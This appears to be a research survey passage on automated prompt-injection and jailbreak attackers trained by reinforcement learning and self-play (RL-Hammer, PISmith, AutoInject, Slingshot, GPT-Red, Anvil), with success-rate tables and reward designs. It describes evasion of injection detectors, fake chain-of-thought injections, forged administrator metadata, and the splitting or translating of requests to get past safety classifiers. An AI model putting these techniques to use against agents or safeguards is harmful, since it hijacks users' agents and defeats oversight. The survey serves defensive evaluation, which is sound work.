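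Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the attacker on 310 cases from InjecAgent, a test bed in which the agent has only two tools, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's. An automatic check tested whether the agent called the right tool with the right parameters. Training took about 99,000 attempts, with eight per case in each of 40 passes through the data. The table shows the attack success rate on 100 held-out cases.

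| Target | Better of two handwritten attacks | Untrained attacker | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 3% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 77% |

They trained a separate attacker for each row of the table, and the one for GPT-5 also trained against GPT-5-mini. They claim at least 80% success on every target, but their reported rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are below 80%. A gradient attack with access to Meta-SecAlign-8B's weights reached 21% success on that model.

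Attackers trained against one model transferred unpredictably to others. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% on Claude Sonnet 4, but 1% on GPT-5 and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The one trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 99% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model.

InjecAgent is an easy setting for an attacker because the agent has few tools to choose from. On AgentDojo, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for a fixed attack that names the right tools. When the researchers gave the agents the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests, GPT-4o completed only 63% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 40%. Many of the failed attacks may therefore reflect the agents' limited ability to do the tasks more than their resistance to attack.

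RL-Hammer's attackers each tended to settle on one pattern, a form of mode collapse. One attacker added polite sentences before and after its instruction, so a tester could reuse those sentences without running the attacker. Another gave stern orders to drop the original task.

The attacks were also hard to filter. Two injection detectors caught 16% and 17% of the prompts RL-Hammer generated against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a filter for unnatural text caught none. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, caught 85%. When Wen and colleagues added a reward for evading that judge, all four detection rates fell to zero, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

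RL-Hammer has since become a standard test for new defences. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses it against GPT-5.6-Luna, with an undefended GPT-OSS-20B as the easy target. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the main target three times the weight of the easy one. With this weighting, beating only the main target gives a reward of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for beating only the easy one. This steers the attacker towards the main target once it has begun to succeed there.

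### Keeping the attacker exploring

PISmith trains against the hard target alone and replaces GRPO's KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The KL penalty also encourages varied output, but it pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model that hasn't learned effective attacks. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because otherwise it would push the attacker into writing incoherent text. It is up to ten times larger when successes are rare and shrinks as they become common.

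The other change multiplies the advantage of each success when successes are rare. With r̄ as the share of successes, the multiplier is

γ = 1 + 4 · (0.5 − r̄) / 0.5

for r̄ below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. In the group with one success out of eight, r̄ is 0.125 and γ is 4, so the success has an advantage of about 10.6 instead of 2.65. In plain GRPO, the advantages add up to zero, which means that one success counts for as much as the seven failures together. PISmith makes it count for four times as much. But multiplying can't help a group with no success, because every advantage is still zero. The entropy bonus has to produce the successes that the multiplier then amplifies.

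Yin and colleagues' ablations fit this account. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 attacker on 100 question-answering cases and tested it against Meta-SecAlign-8B on 13 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered question answering, document retrieval and long texts, but not tool use. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each attack had worked.

| Attacker | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
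| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| PISmith without the multiplier | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |

With ten attempts per case, PISmith succeeded on nearly every case and RL-Hammer on 70%. TAP averaged 11% and PAIR 16%, but both used the same 4-billion-parameter model to write their attacks and might have done much better with a stronger one. A third search method, which started from handwritten prompt injection strategies, reached 21%.

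That third search, which used handwritten strategies, did better against weaker defences. Yin and colleagues also tested an undefended Qwen3 model and seven defences added to it. The search succeeded 99% of the time on the undefended model, compared with 92% for a single attempt by PISmith, and it matched or beat a single attempt on five of the seven defences. With ten attempts, PISmith did better on all of them. Training has the clearest advantage when the target is hard and when each case allows only a few attempts.

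PISmith's advantage over RL-Hammer nearly disappeared on InjecAgent, where both succeeded in at least 86% of single attempts against every target. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, which includes the Workspace cases that PISmith trained on, PISmith succeeded in 62% of attempts against GPT-4o-mini and 24% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 23% and 2% for the best fixed attacks. Adding training cases from a second, more varied agent benchmark raised the rate against GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52%, so the original training data had limited the attacker.

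*AutoDojo* independently tested RL-Hammer and PISmith against GPT-4o-mini. It first gave both the same number of runs as the benchmark's own attack generator, then trained them for as long as their developers recommend, which for PISmith meant about 45,000 attempts. Both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo's generator remained the strongest attack against eight defences. An attacker trained on too few attempts can therefore make a defence look safer than it is, and even a fully trained one may miss attacks that another method finds.

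### Scoring failed attempts

Sparse reward is less of a problem if the scorer can tell one failure from another. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, introduced AutoInject, which asks a feedback model to compare each new attack with the best one so far. The feedback model's estimated probability that the new attack is better becomes part of the reward:

reward = 0.7 · attack success + 0.3 · user task completed + γ · comparison score

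Here γ is the weight of the comparison, which starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.1 once half the queries are used. Eight failed attacks will usually get different comparison scores, so GRPO can learn from them. The term for the user's task favours attacks that the user is less likely to notice.

The early weights give the feedback model enough influence that a failed attack can receive a higher reward than one that hijacks the agent. An attack that fails, leaves the user's task intact and has a comparison score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.9 = 1.02. One that hijacks the agent but ruins the user's task, with a comparison score of 0.3, receives 0.7 + 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.94.

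AutoInject updates the attacker's weights but restarts training for each pair of user task and attacker task, so it is closer to a search than to RL-Hammer. The attacker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, has at most 260 queries per pair to find a suffix of up to 30 tokens for a fixed AgentDojo attack. The table compares AutoInject with a search that had the same scorer and budget but randomly changed 30% of the best suffix's tokens at each step.

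| Target | Best fixed attack | Random changes | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Banking only) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |

Much of the gain over fixed attacks comes from having up to 260 tries and a detailed score. Random changes account for about 25 of the 27.5 percentage points gained on GPT-4.1-nano, but only 10 of the 34 gained on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

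An ablation on the 144 Banking cases separates training from repetition more cleanly, because the same model writes the suffixes in every version.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without comparison scores | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The last version, best-of-N sampling, does nearly as well as AutoInject against the easy target but less than half as well against the hard one. On GPT-5-nano, weight updates alone gain about 8 percentage points, comparison scores alone gain 2, and the two together gain 19.

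The comparisons with other searches are less decisive. Evolutionary search succeeded on 13.9% of the same GPT-5-nano cases, but Chen and colleagues limited it to the same 1.5-billion-parameter writer, whereas Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 80 cases against Qwen3-4B, AutoInject succeeded 42.5% of the time and evolutionary search 40.0%, a difference of two cases. Hofer and colleagues' tree search succeeded 45.2% of the time against the same model, also on 80 cases.

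On the 32 hardest cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded in seven and the best fixed attack in one.

Agents seem to complete more of their users' tasks under AutoInject's attacks than without them. GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of user tasks without an attack and 90.2% under attack. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to rewarding the attacker when the agent completes the user's task, but their metric also inflates the figure. It counts a case as a success if any attack achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's, or if no attack worked and the agent finished the user's task at least once. With up to 260 runs, the agent has many more chances to finish.

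After training on GPT-5-nano, AutoInject's suffixes carried over to new models and tasks significantly better than RL-Hammer's attacks on four of five targets, in a test with eight new cases. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, they succeeded 48.3% of the time, compared with 25.0% for RL-Hammer. But RL-Hammer had only 3,900 training queries, about 4% of what its developers used, so the test is weak evidence of how a fully trained version would perform.

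A comparison score isn't always useful. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes a similar attacker with the weight of the comparison set to zero. Successes became frequent after about 200 training steps, and before that the comparison had rewarded suffixes more for being different than for being effective. The attacker had about 19,000 attempts per target, enough to reach frequent successes without the comparison. It broke five undefended models on 91% to 100% of test cases, counting a case as broken if any of eight suffixes worked. The attacker only had to make the model begin its reply with a certain word, which is much easier than getting an agent to make a particular tool call.

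### Slingshot

The attackers described so far plant text in advance, whereas *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) trains an attacker, Slingshot, to hold a conversation. Slingshot has no tools and talks to an agent that has them. For example, an outsider's scheduling agent might negotiate a meeting time with an office assistant while trying to get it to reveal private data. The data the assistant reads contains no planted instructions, so the conversation is the only means of attack.

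Slingshot is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that attacks the 32-billion-parameter version. It receives the target's replies and shortened tool results, and can send up to three messages. It is trained with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that limits the weight of unlikely tokens without dropping them from the update. This helps the attacker learn from unusual wording that works.

An automatic check gives 1 point if the target makes the required tool calls. A judge adds up to 1 point for the quality of the attempt, whether or not it succeeded. The program then multiplies the total by 0.5 if the target refused, by 0.4 if it ended the conversation, and by 0.2 or less if the attacker wrote gibberish. A failed attempt with a quality score of 0.8 earns 0.8 if the target misunderstood and 0.4 if it refused. Like RL-Hammer, Slingshot trains against an easy and a hard target, but its two targets are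 the same model with different system prompts. The stricter prompt instructs the model to treat every message as potentially malicious.

The choice of training tasks also keeps rewards from becoming too sparse. Nellessen and Kachman wrote 575 harmful tasks in AgentDojo's environments and had the untrained attacker try each one 100 times. They trained on 70 tasks with success rates of 6% to 20%. At those rates, a group of 16 attempts has a 63% to 97% chance of containing at least one success. They tested on 41 other tasks. On each of these, the untrained attacker succeeded at least once but no more than 6% of the time, and more than 80% of its failures involved a refusal.

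| Measure on the 41 held-out tasks | Untrained attacker | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Tasks solved within ten attempts | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Attempts in which the target refused | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| Expected attempts to first success, on solved tasks | 52.3 | 1.3 |

The untrained attacker scored low partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks, but Slingshot still succeeded on most of them without having seen them in training. The drop from 52.3 attempts to 1.3 covers only tasks that each attacker solved at least once in 100 attempts, so it excludes tasks where Slingshot always failed. About a fifth of the tasks remained unsolved after ten attempts.

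Training took 156 GPU-hours and about 118,000 conversations. If the trained attacker saves 51 attempts per task, it must be used on about 2,300 tasks before it saves as many target runs as its training used. Without the judge's quality score, the success rate was 58.5%, but that version also trained on single messages instead of conversations. The quality score seems to help, but the automatic check provides most of the feedback the attacker needs to learn.

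Nellessen and Kachman then ran the attacker on other models without further training. The table includes two untrained attackers, one with a neutral prompt that only states the goal and one with a prompt that encourages deception.

| Target | Untrained, neutral prompt | Untrained, deceptive prompt | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
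| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The Gemini result is less striking than it looks because plain requests already worked 40.7% of the time and the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. On the last three models, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker with the deceptive prompt. GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refused at least 99% of attempts.

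Attacks succeeded more often against Meta-SecAlign-8B than against Llama 3.1 8B, the model it is based on. Nellessen and Kachman suggest that training against one kind of attack may weaken a model against others. However, Meta-SecAlign was trained to ignore instructions in a separate channel for untrusted data, and the attacker in this test used the channel for trusted instructions.

### Short commands and long plans

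Slingshot learned to write short commands that look like system instructions and demand exact execution without confirmation, rather than the elaborate social engineering Nellessen and Kachman had expected. Attackers from other training runs varied this approach, for example by adding a string of upbeat business phrases to the end of the command.

To test whether conversation helped, they trained another attacker that could send only one message. Its success rate on the held-out tasks peaked at 73.1%, compared with 77.4% for the version with three messages. The single-message attacker could write up to 1,024 tokens but used about 70. When the researchers removed the penalty for gibberish, its messages often reached that limit, mostly by repeating the same demand.

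So an attacker doesn't need a long plan to defeat this target, and a tester can reasonably try single commands before running a search over conversations. The experiment is weaker evidence that long plans are useless, because the conversational attacker could send only three messages of at most 64 tokens each, which left little room for gradual persuasion. It was also instructed to finish in as few turns as possible.

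Reinforcement learning itself favours short attacks, because it can only reinforce what the attacker happens to try. Suppose a blunt command works 1% of the time, while a persuasive approach takes three messages, and the attacker has a 10% chance of getting each one right. The persuasive approach then works 0.1% of the time. In groups of 16 attempts, the command succeeds at least once in 15% of groups and the persuasive approach in 1.6%. The attacker will probably learn to give commands long before it can learn to persuade, even if persuasion would eventually work better.

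The other trained attackers don't settle the question, because RL-Hammer and PISmith write a single injection and AutoInject's suffixes have at most 30 tokens. One family of AutoInject's suffixes is nearly nonsense and built around a misspelt "hallelujah". The most successful suffix in that family worked on 70 of 949 cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models that resisted Slingshot would be a better test, since short commands failed on them almost every time. Nellessen and Kachman didn't train against those models, so longer conversations might succeed there. In Huang and colleagues' attacks, judge scores kept rising until about the sixth turn, while Slingshot had three turns.

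A single injection can also set off a long series of actions, as happened when OpenAI used a trained attacker against its own browser agent. The agent then does most of the planning, because it works out how to carry out the injected task.

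## Attackers trained against improving defenders

An attacker that trains against a fixed target eventually learns little from it. Once nearly every attempt succeeds, few GRPO groups contain both successes and failures for the attacker to learn from, just as when nearly every attempt fails. Training also gives the attacker no incentive to look for another weakness.

Self-play trains the defender as well as the attacker. When the attacker finds a weakness, the defender learns to resist it, the attacker's success rate falls, and the attacker has to find another weakness. Each side therefore faces progressively harder opponents without anyone having to design a curriculum. If the defender improves too fast, however, the attacker's rewards become sparse again. The two can also cycle through the same strategies if the defender forgets how to resist old attacks while learning to resist new ones.

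Developers can get some of the same effect by working in rounds. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI trained an attacker, trained the browser agent on the attacks it found, and released the hardened agent to all users in December 2025. In one of those attacks, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf. With self-play, each round takes a single training step instead of a product update.

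### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used self-play to train chat models to resist jailbreaks. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request, and the defender answers the rewritten version. Each role reasons in private first, and the other sees only the final text. A classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.

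Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmful, and the other half only look harmful. For example, one harmless request is for a program that reads public government files, and the harmful version would be for a program that deletes them. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Without the harmless half, the defender could win every game by refusing everything.

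The method rests on a result from game theory. Let r be the score for a request and its answer, from −1 to 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of E[r(request, answer)]

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium never has an expected score below 0 on any request, provided that a refusal always scores 0. To see why, suppose the defender averaged −0.2 on some request. The attacker could send that request every time, so the defender's overall average at equilibrium must be −0.2 or lower. But the defender could raise its average to 0 by refusing everything, so this isn't an equilibrium.

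This guarantee is hard to use in practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach an exact equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the answer passes the scoring model. The proof also assumes that the attacker can switch to any request, but a trained attacker is limited to those it finds. Refusing also has a downside for an agent, because it leaves the user's task undone.

The table shows the share of adversarial test prompts that led Qwen2.5-14B to give a harmful answer, before training and after two kinds of reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training also included ordinary conversation to preserve the model's general abilities.

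| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

A defender trained on fixed attacks quickly learned to resist nearly all of them, but it did worse than the self-play defender on three of the four tests. This would be expected if a defender stops learning anything new from a fixed set of attacks. The comparison isn't quite even, since self-play used about 50% more training samples.

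The self-play defender was also harder to break with attacks that adapt. PAIR succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8% against the original model. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only single messages, so the defender was not trained against gradual persuasion.

Liu and colleagues found that an attacker varied its tactics more when the defender was trained too. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play it used no tactic in more than 30%.

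### What GPT-Red can edit and see

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) applied self-play to agents on a far larger scale. OpenAI built the attacker, also called GPT-Red, for internal use and announced it in July 2026. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time, and its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

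OpenAI adapted most of the training scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models' abilities. These include web browsing, email and calendars, coding, and working from screenshots. Some scenarios require the attacker to put its instructions inside an image, such as a scanned receipt. Others cover direct injections and jailbreaks.

In an indirect injection, GPT-Red can change one tool response or a small set of ordinary files. It might replace a single search result or edit a market report the agent has downloaded. It can't change how the search tool works or edit privileged files such as AGENTS.md, which holds a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. Automatic checks and language model judges reject attacks that break these rules.

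GPT-Red is usually given the user's latest message and the original content of whatever it may edit. If it attacked the office assistant, it could rewrite the description of one invitation and, unlike the outsider, would have the user's message about 15 May. GPT-Red can also run the defender a limited number of times, and it is sometimes given the full trajectory and the probabilities of the defender's tokens. The limits on editing are realistic, but GPT-Red has more information than most outsiders would.

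### Search inside one rollout

In beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, an outside program decides which drafts to revise and which to drop. GPT-Red makes those decisions itself, within a single rollout. It has a terminal and a tool for querying the defender. It writes a draft to a file and submits it to the tool, which inserts the draft at the chosen place, runs the defender, and returns the results. These can include scores from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the draft, go back to an older one, or start several new versions.

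GPT-Red can also write code to run the search. In one direct injection scenario, the defender's instructions were to report the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a program that ran five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions produced the wrong brand every time, and the fifth did so once in five runs. GPT-Red submitted one of the four. Running the queries from a program also keeps their full transcripts from filling the attacker's context window.

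In another scenario, GPT-Red worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible values into groups and testing which group contained it. A tree search designed to reword prompts could not have used this strategy.

Because the whole search is one rollout, the reward for the final attack reinforces how GPT-Red searched as well as the text it wrote. This also makes the search harder to study. Jao and Lampinen could replace their ranking with random choice and leave everything else unchanged, but GPT-Red has no separate selection rule to replace. Wallace and colleagues did compare ways of using the same number of queries, and found that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each result than when it made independent attempts.

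### The training loop

Each iteration of self-play has seven steps:

1. The program samples a scenario, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of several defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in a tool response, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending an API key to an outside server.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
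4. The program checks the attack and the scenario. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack and resumes the defender's run from that point.
6. It scores whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

For indirect injections, step 6 rewards the attacker if the office assistant sends the outsider's greeting, and the defender if the assistant ignores the greeting and summarises the appointments. The two rewards are therefore not exact opposites, and refusing everything is a poor strategy for the defender because the appointments would go unsummarised.

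Wallace and colleagues studied the loop in smaller experiments with direct injections. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early in training, and more complex attacks only later. One of these was the "fake chain of thought", in which planted text imitates the agent's reasoning and the agent treats it as a conclusion it has already reached.

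They also checked whether the two models were just cycling through the same strategies, by testing copies of both from different points in training against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker was gaining skills and not just adjusting to its current opponent.

### Frozen attackers and multiple defenders

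Wallace and colleagues tested what training the attacker adds by training defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen language model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the same kind of model with the query tool, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender (self-play). The self-play defender improved fastest and ended up most resistant to held-out direct injections. However, most of the attack sets in that evaluation came from trained attackers, so the comparison may favour a defender that faced similar attacks during training.

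Attackers trained against a fixed defender did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more prone to mode collapse.

Self-play against a single defender wasn't enough to prevent mode collapse either. In early runs, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many defenders helped, especially if each was strong against different attacks. No single approach worked on all of them, so the attacker had an incentive to probe each defender for its weakness.

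Wallace and colleagues demonstrated this with nine defenders whose weights stayed fixed. After training, they replayed the attacks written for each defender against the other eight, and many didn't transfer. So an attacker can learn to adapt by training against varied defenders, even if none of them is learning. The full version of GPT-Red trained against defenders that were both varied and learning, and they don't report how much each property contributed.

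### Tests on unfamiliar targets

OpenAI tested GPT-Red outside its training scenarios using a 2025 public contest in which people wrote indirect injections for a range of agents. OpenAI rebuilt the contest's environments, removed the human attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. In the accompanying research paper, Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison in terms of average attack success rates, which may differ from the share of scenarios with at least one success.

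GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could use the query tool. GPT-Red did better still, so its 71-point lead over people reflects both being able to test drafts and the additional training.

Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than human red teamers in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The contest couldn't test for this, since its environments and goals were set in advance. GPT-Red's training did produce at least one new class of attack, the fake chain of thought, which an early version found independently at around the same time as other researchers.

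OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation in which to practise. It had three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the minimum
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50
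- cancel another customer's order

It achieved all three against the real agent by adding false metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system, at least when the simulation is a close copy. However, the result covers only one agent, and most outsiders wouldn't have such a copy to practise on.

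Another test used a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini and ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data. GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones.

### How much GPT-5.6 improved

OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. GPT-Red first trained through self-play against models up to GPT-5.5. After that training ended, it generated attacks that OpenAI included in GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker that was no longer changing.

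| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test set |
| New indirect injections in the contest environments | GPT-Red | Less than 4% succeeded |
| Direct injections in held-out environments | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Fake chain of thought | An earlier trained attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
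| Indirect injections from the 2025 contest | People | Resisted all |

The first row looks much worse than the others because Wallace and colleagues deliberately made those tests hard. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left one dataset from each type of task, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks, so what it learned carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but it still failed often on some test sets.

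The attacks in the first four rows all come from attackers that OpenAI trained. A model that has trained on GPT-Red's attacks could learn to recognise their style without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. In the contest environments, GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, which makes the result of less than 4% stronger evidence than a replay of old attacks would be. But GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6, and a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

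The human attacks are independent of GPT-Red, and after the researchers corrected one grading error, none had succeeded against GPT-5.6. But they are fixed attacks written for older models, and people had succeeded only 13% of the time against GPT-5.1, so there was limited room for improvement. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust, a set of direct injections that people wrote while playing an online game. Wallace and colleagues don't report a test in which people, or an attacker developed elsewhere, adapted their attacks to GPT-5.6.

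Comparisons with earlier models are also hard to interpret because OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors for several releases. Wallace and colleagues write that this began with GPT-5.2, while the announcement gives GPT-5.3. This makes GPT-5.1 a cleaner baseline than GPT-5.5, but it differs from GPT-5.6 in many other ways.

OpenAI reports that the hardening didn't affect GPT-5.6's general capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. The tests covered the model without the monitoring and other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers should succeed less often. GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks, so the results provide less evidence about those.

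### Anvil

Anthropic's Anvil also lets a language model run the search, but it relies on Claude's existing abilities instead of training an attacker by self-play. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised Anthropic's results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, each attacking a model protected by safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. Researchers can suggest opening strategies, such as splitting a request over several turns or asking in another language, and Claude revises its approach after each response.

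Most of Anvil's attacks are jailbreaks, and some target agents. In one set of tests, the target had to carry out a complete cyberattack in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations of task and model, taking 30 minutes to 3.5 hours for each. Outside experts tried 22 of the combinations and reported 11 successes, but nine of those used a less protected model to write or run some of the code. Anthropic counted only attacks in which the protected model did all the work.

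Anvil mainly split tasks into parts that looked harmless and reworded or translated blocked requests until a version got through. In more than 84% of sessions, it made at least five attempts in a row to find the classifier's boundary.

Anthropic's previous automated attacker could also return to an earlier point in a conversation, but it had no tools for checking the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. With a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from seeing the scores, which an outside attacker might not be able to do.

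In the biosecurity tests, Anvil tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions past three generations of classifier. It found a more serious jailbreak than human testers in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched them in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours. In one of the bug bounty programmes, people spent more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one question.

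Although Anvil was better at making an approach work, people tried a wider range of strategies, which fits Wallace and colleagues' caution about human novelty. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of them, people alone used 18, and Anvil alone used six. The six that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used.

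Anthropic also used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop a model from revealing its hidden reasoning. 智东西 reports three measures of progress:

- When Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%.
- When Anvil could adapt, it needed about three times as many requests as before to succeed in half of its sessions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 to 9,003.
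- In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1.

Anvil could still get through, although it needed more resources to do so. The results on the fixed attacks alone would have suggested that the problem was almost solved. The real traffic provides the most independent evidence because Anvil didn't generate those attacks. But Anthropic introduced other protections over the same period, so it doesn't credit Anvil with the whole improvement.

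## How judges and automatic checks steer the search

A search finds more of whatever its scorer rewards. If a judge scores alarming language highly, beam search, evolutionary search and reinforcement learning will all produce alarming language, whether or not the agent does anything harmful.

### Five kinds of signal

Testers have five main kinds of signal to choose from, and they often combine them.

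| Signal | What it rewards | What it misses | Which searches can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Reaching a goal that the tester wrote into code | Near misses, and harms that nobody wrote into the code | Any, but the scores give no guidance until the first success |
| Judge's graded score | Signs of progress towards the goal | The difference between real harm and text that resembles it | Any, and especially beam and tree searches, which have to rank unfinished attacks |
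| Rubric | Meeting a list of written criteria | Anything not on the list | Any |
| Target's token probabilities | Making a chosen output more likely | What the target does after the chosen words, and harm in other words | Only searches that can see the probabilities (gradient attacks also need the weights) |
| Measured quantity, such as tokens spent | More of that quantity | Every other kind of harm | Any search that can meter the target's runs |

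A learned value estimate, such as Jao and Lampinen's probe, predicts one of these five signals, so it doesn't count as a sixth. Some searches also reward novelty.

### What automatic checks miss

An automatic check works well for the office assistant because the attacker's goal is precise and injected text cannot make the program return the wrong verdict. Nellessen and Kachman see this as an advantage of testing agents rather than chatbots, because a program can confirm that an agent made a forbidden tool call, while deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement.

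That precision also makes the checks strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an AgentDojo-style attack that aims to forward all of a user's unread emails. The check records a failed attack if the agent forwards all but one of the emails or misspells the attacker's address. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that four of five injection benchmarks rely mainly on pass-or-fail tests of this kind, and warns that such tests miss many partial successes.

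One solution is to report two success rates. *Render Before Reading* (2026) gives AgentDojo's strict rate and a relaxed one that also counts harmful tool calls with wrong or incomplete details, such as a transfer to the wrong account. The strict rate estimates how often this attacker would have succeeded, and the relaxed rate estimates how often the agent tried to follow the attacker's instructions. A search for weaknesses would do better to use the relaxed rate, because an attack that makes the agent transfer money to the wrong account needs only a small correction to succeed.

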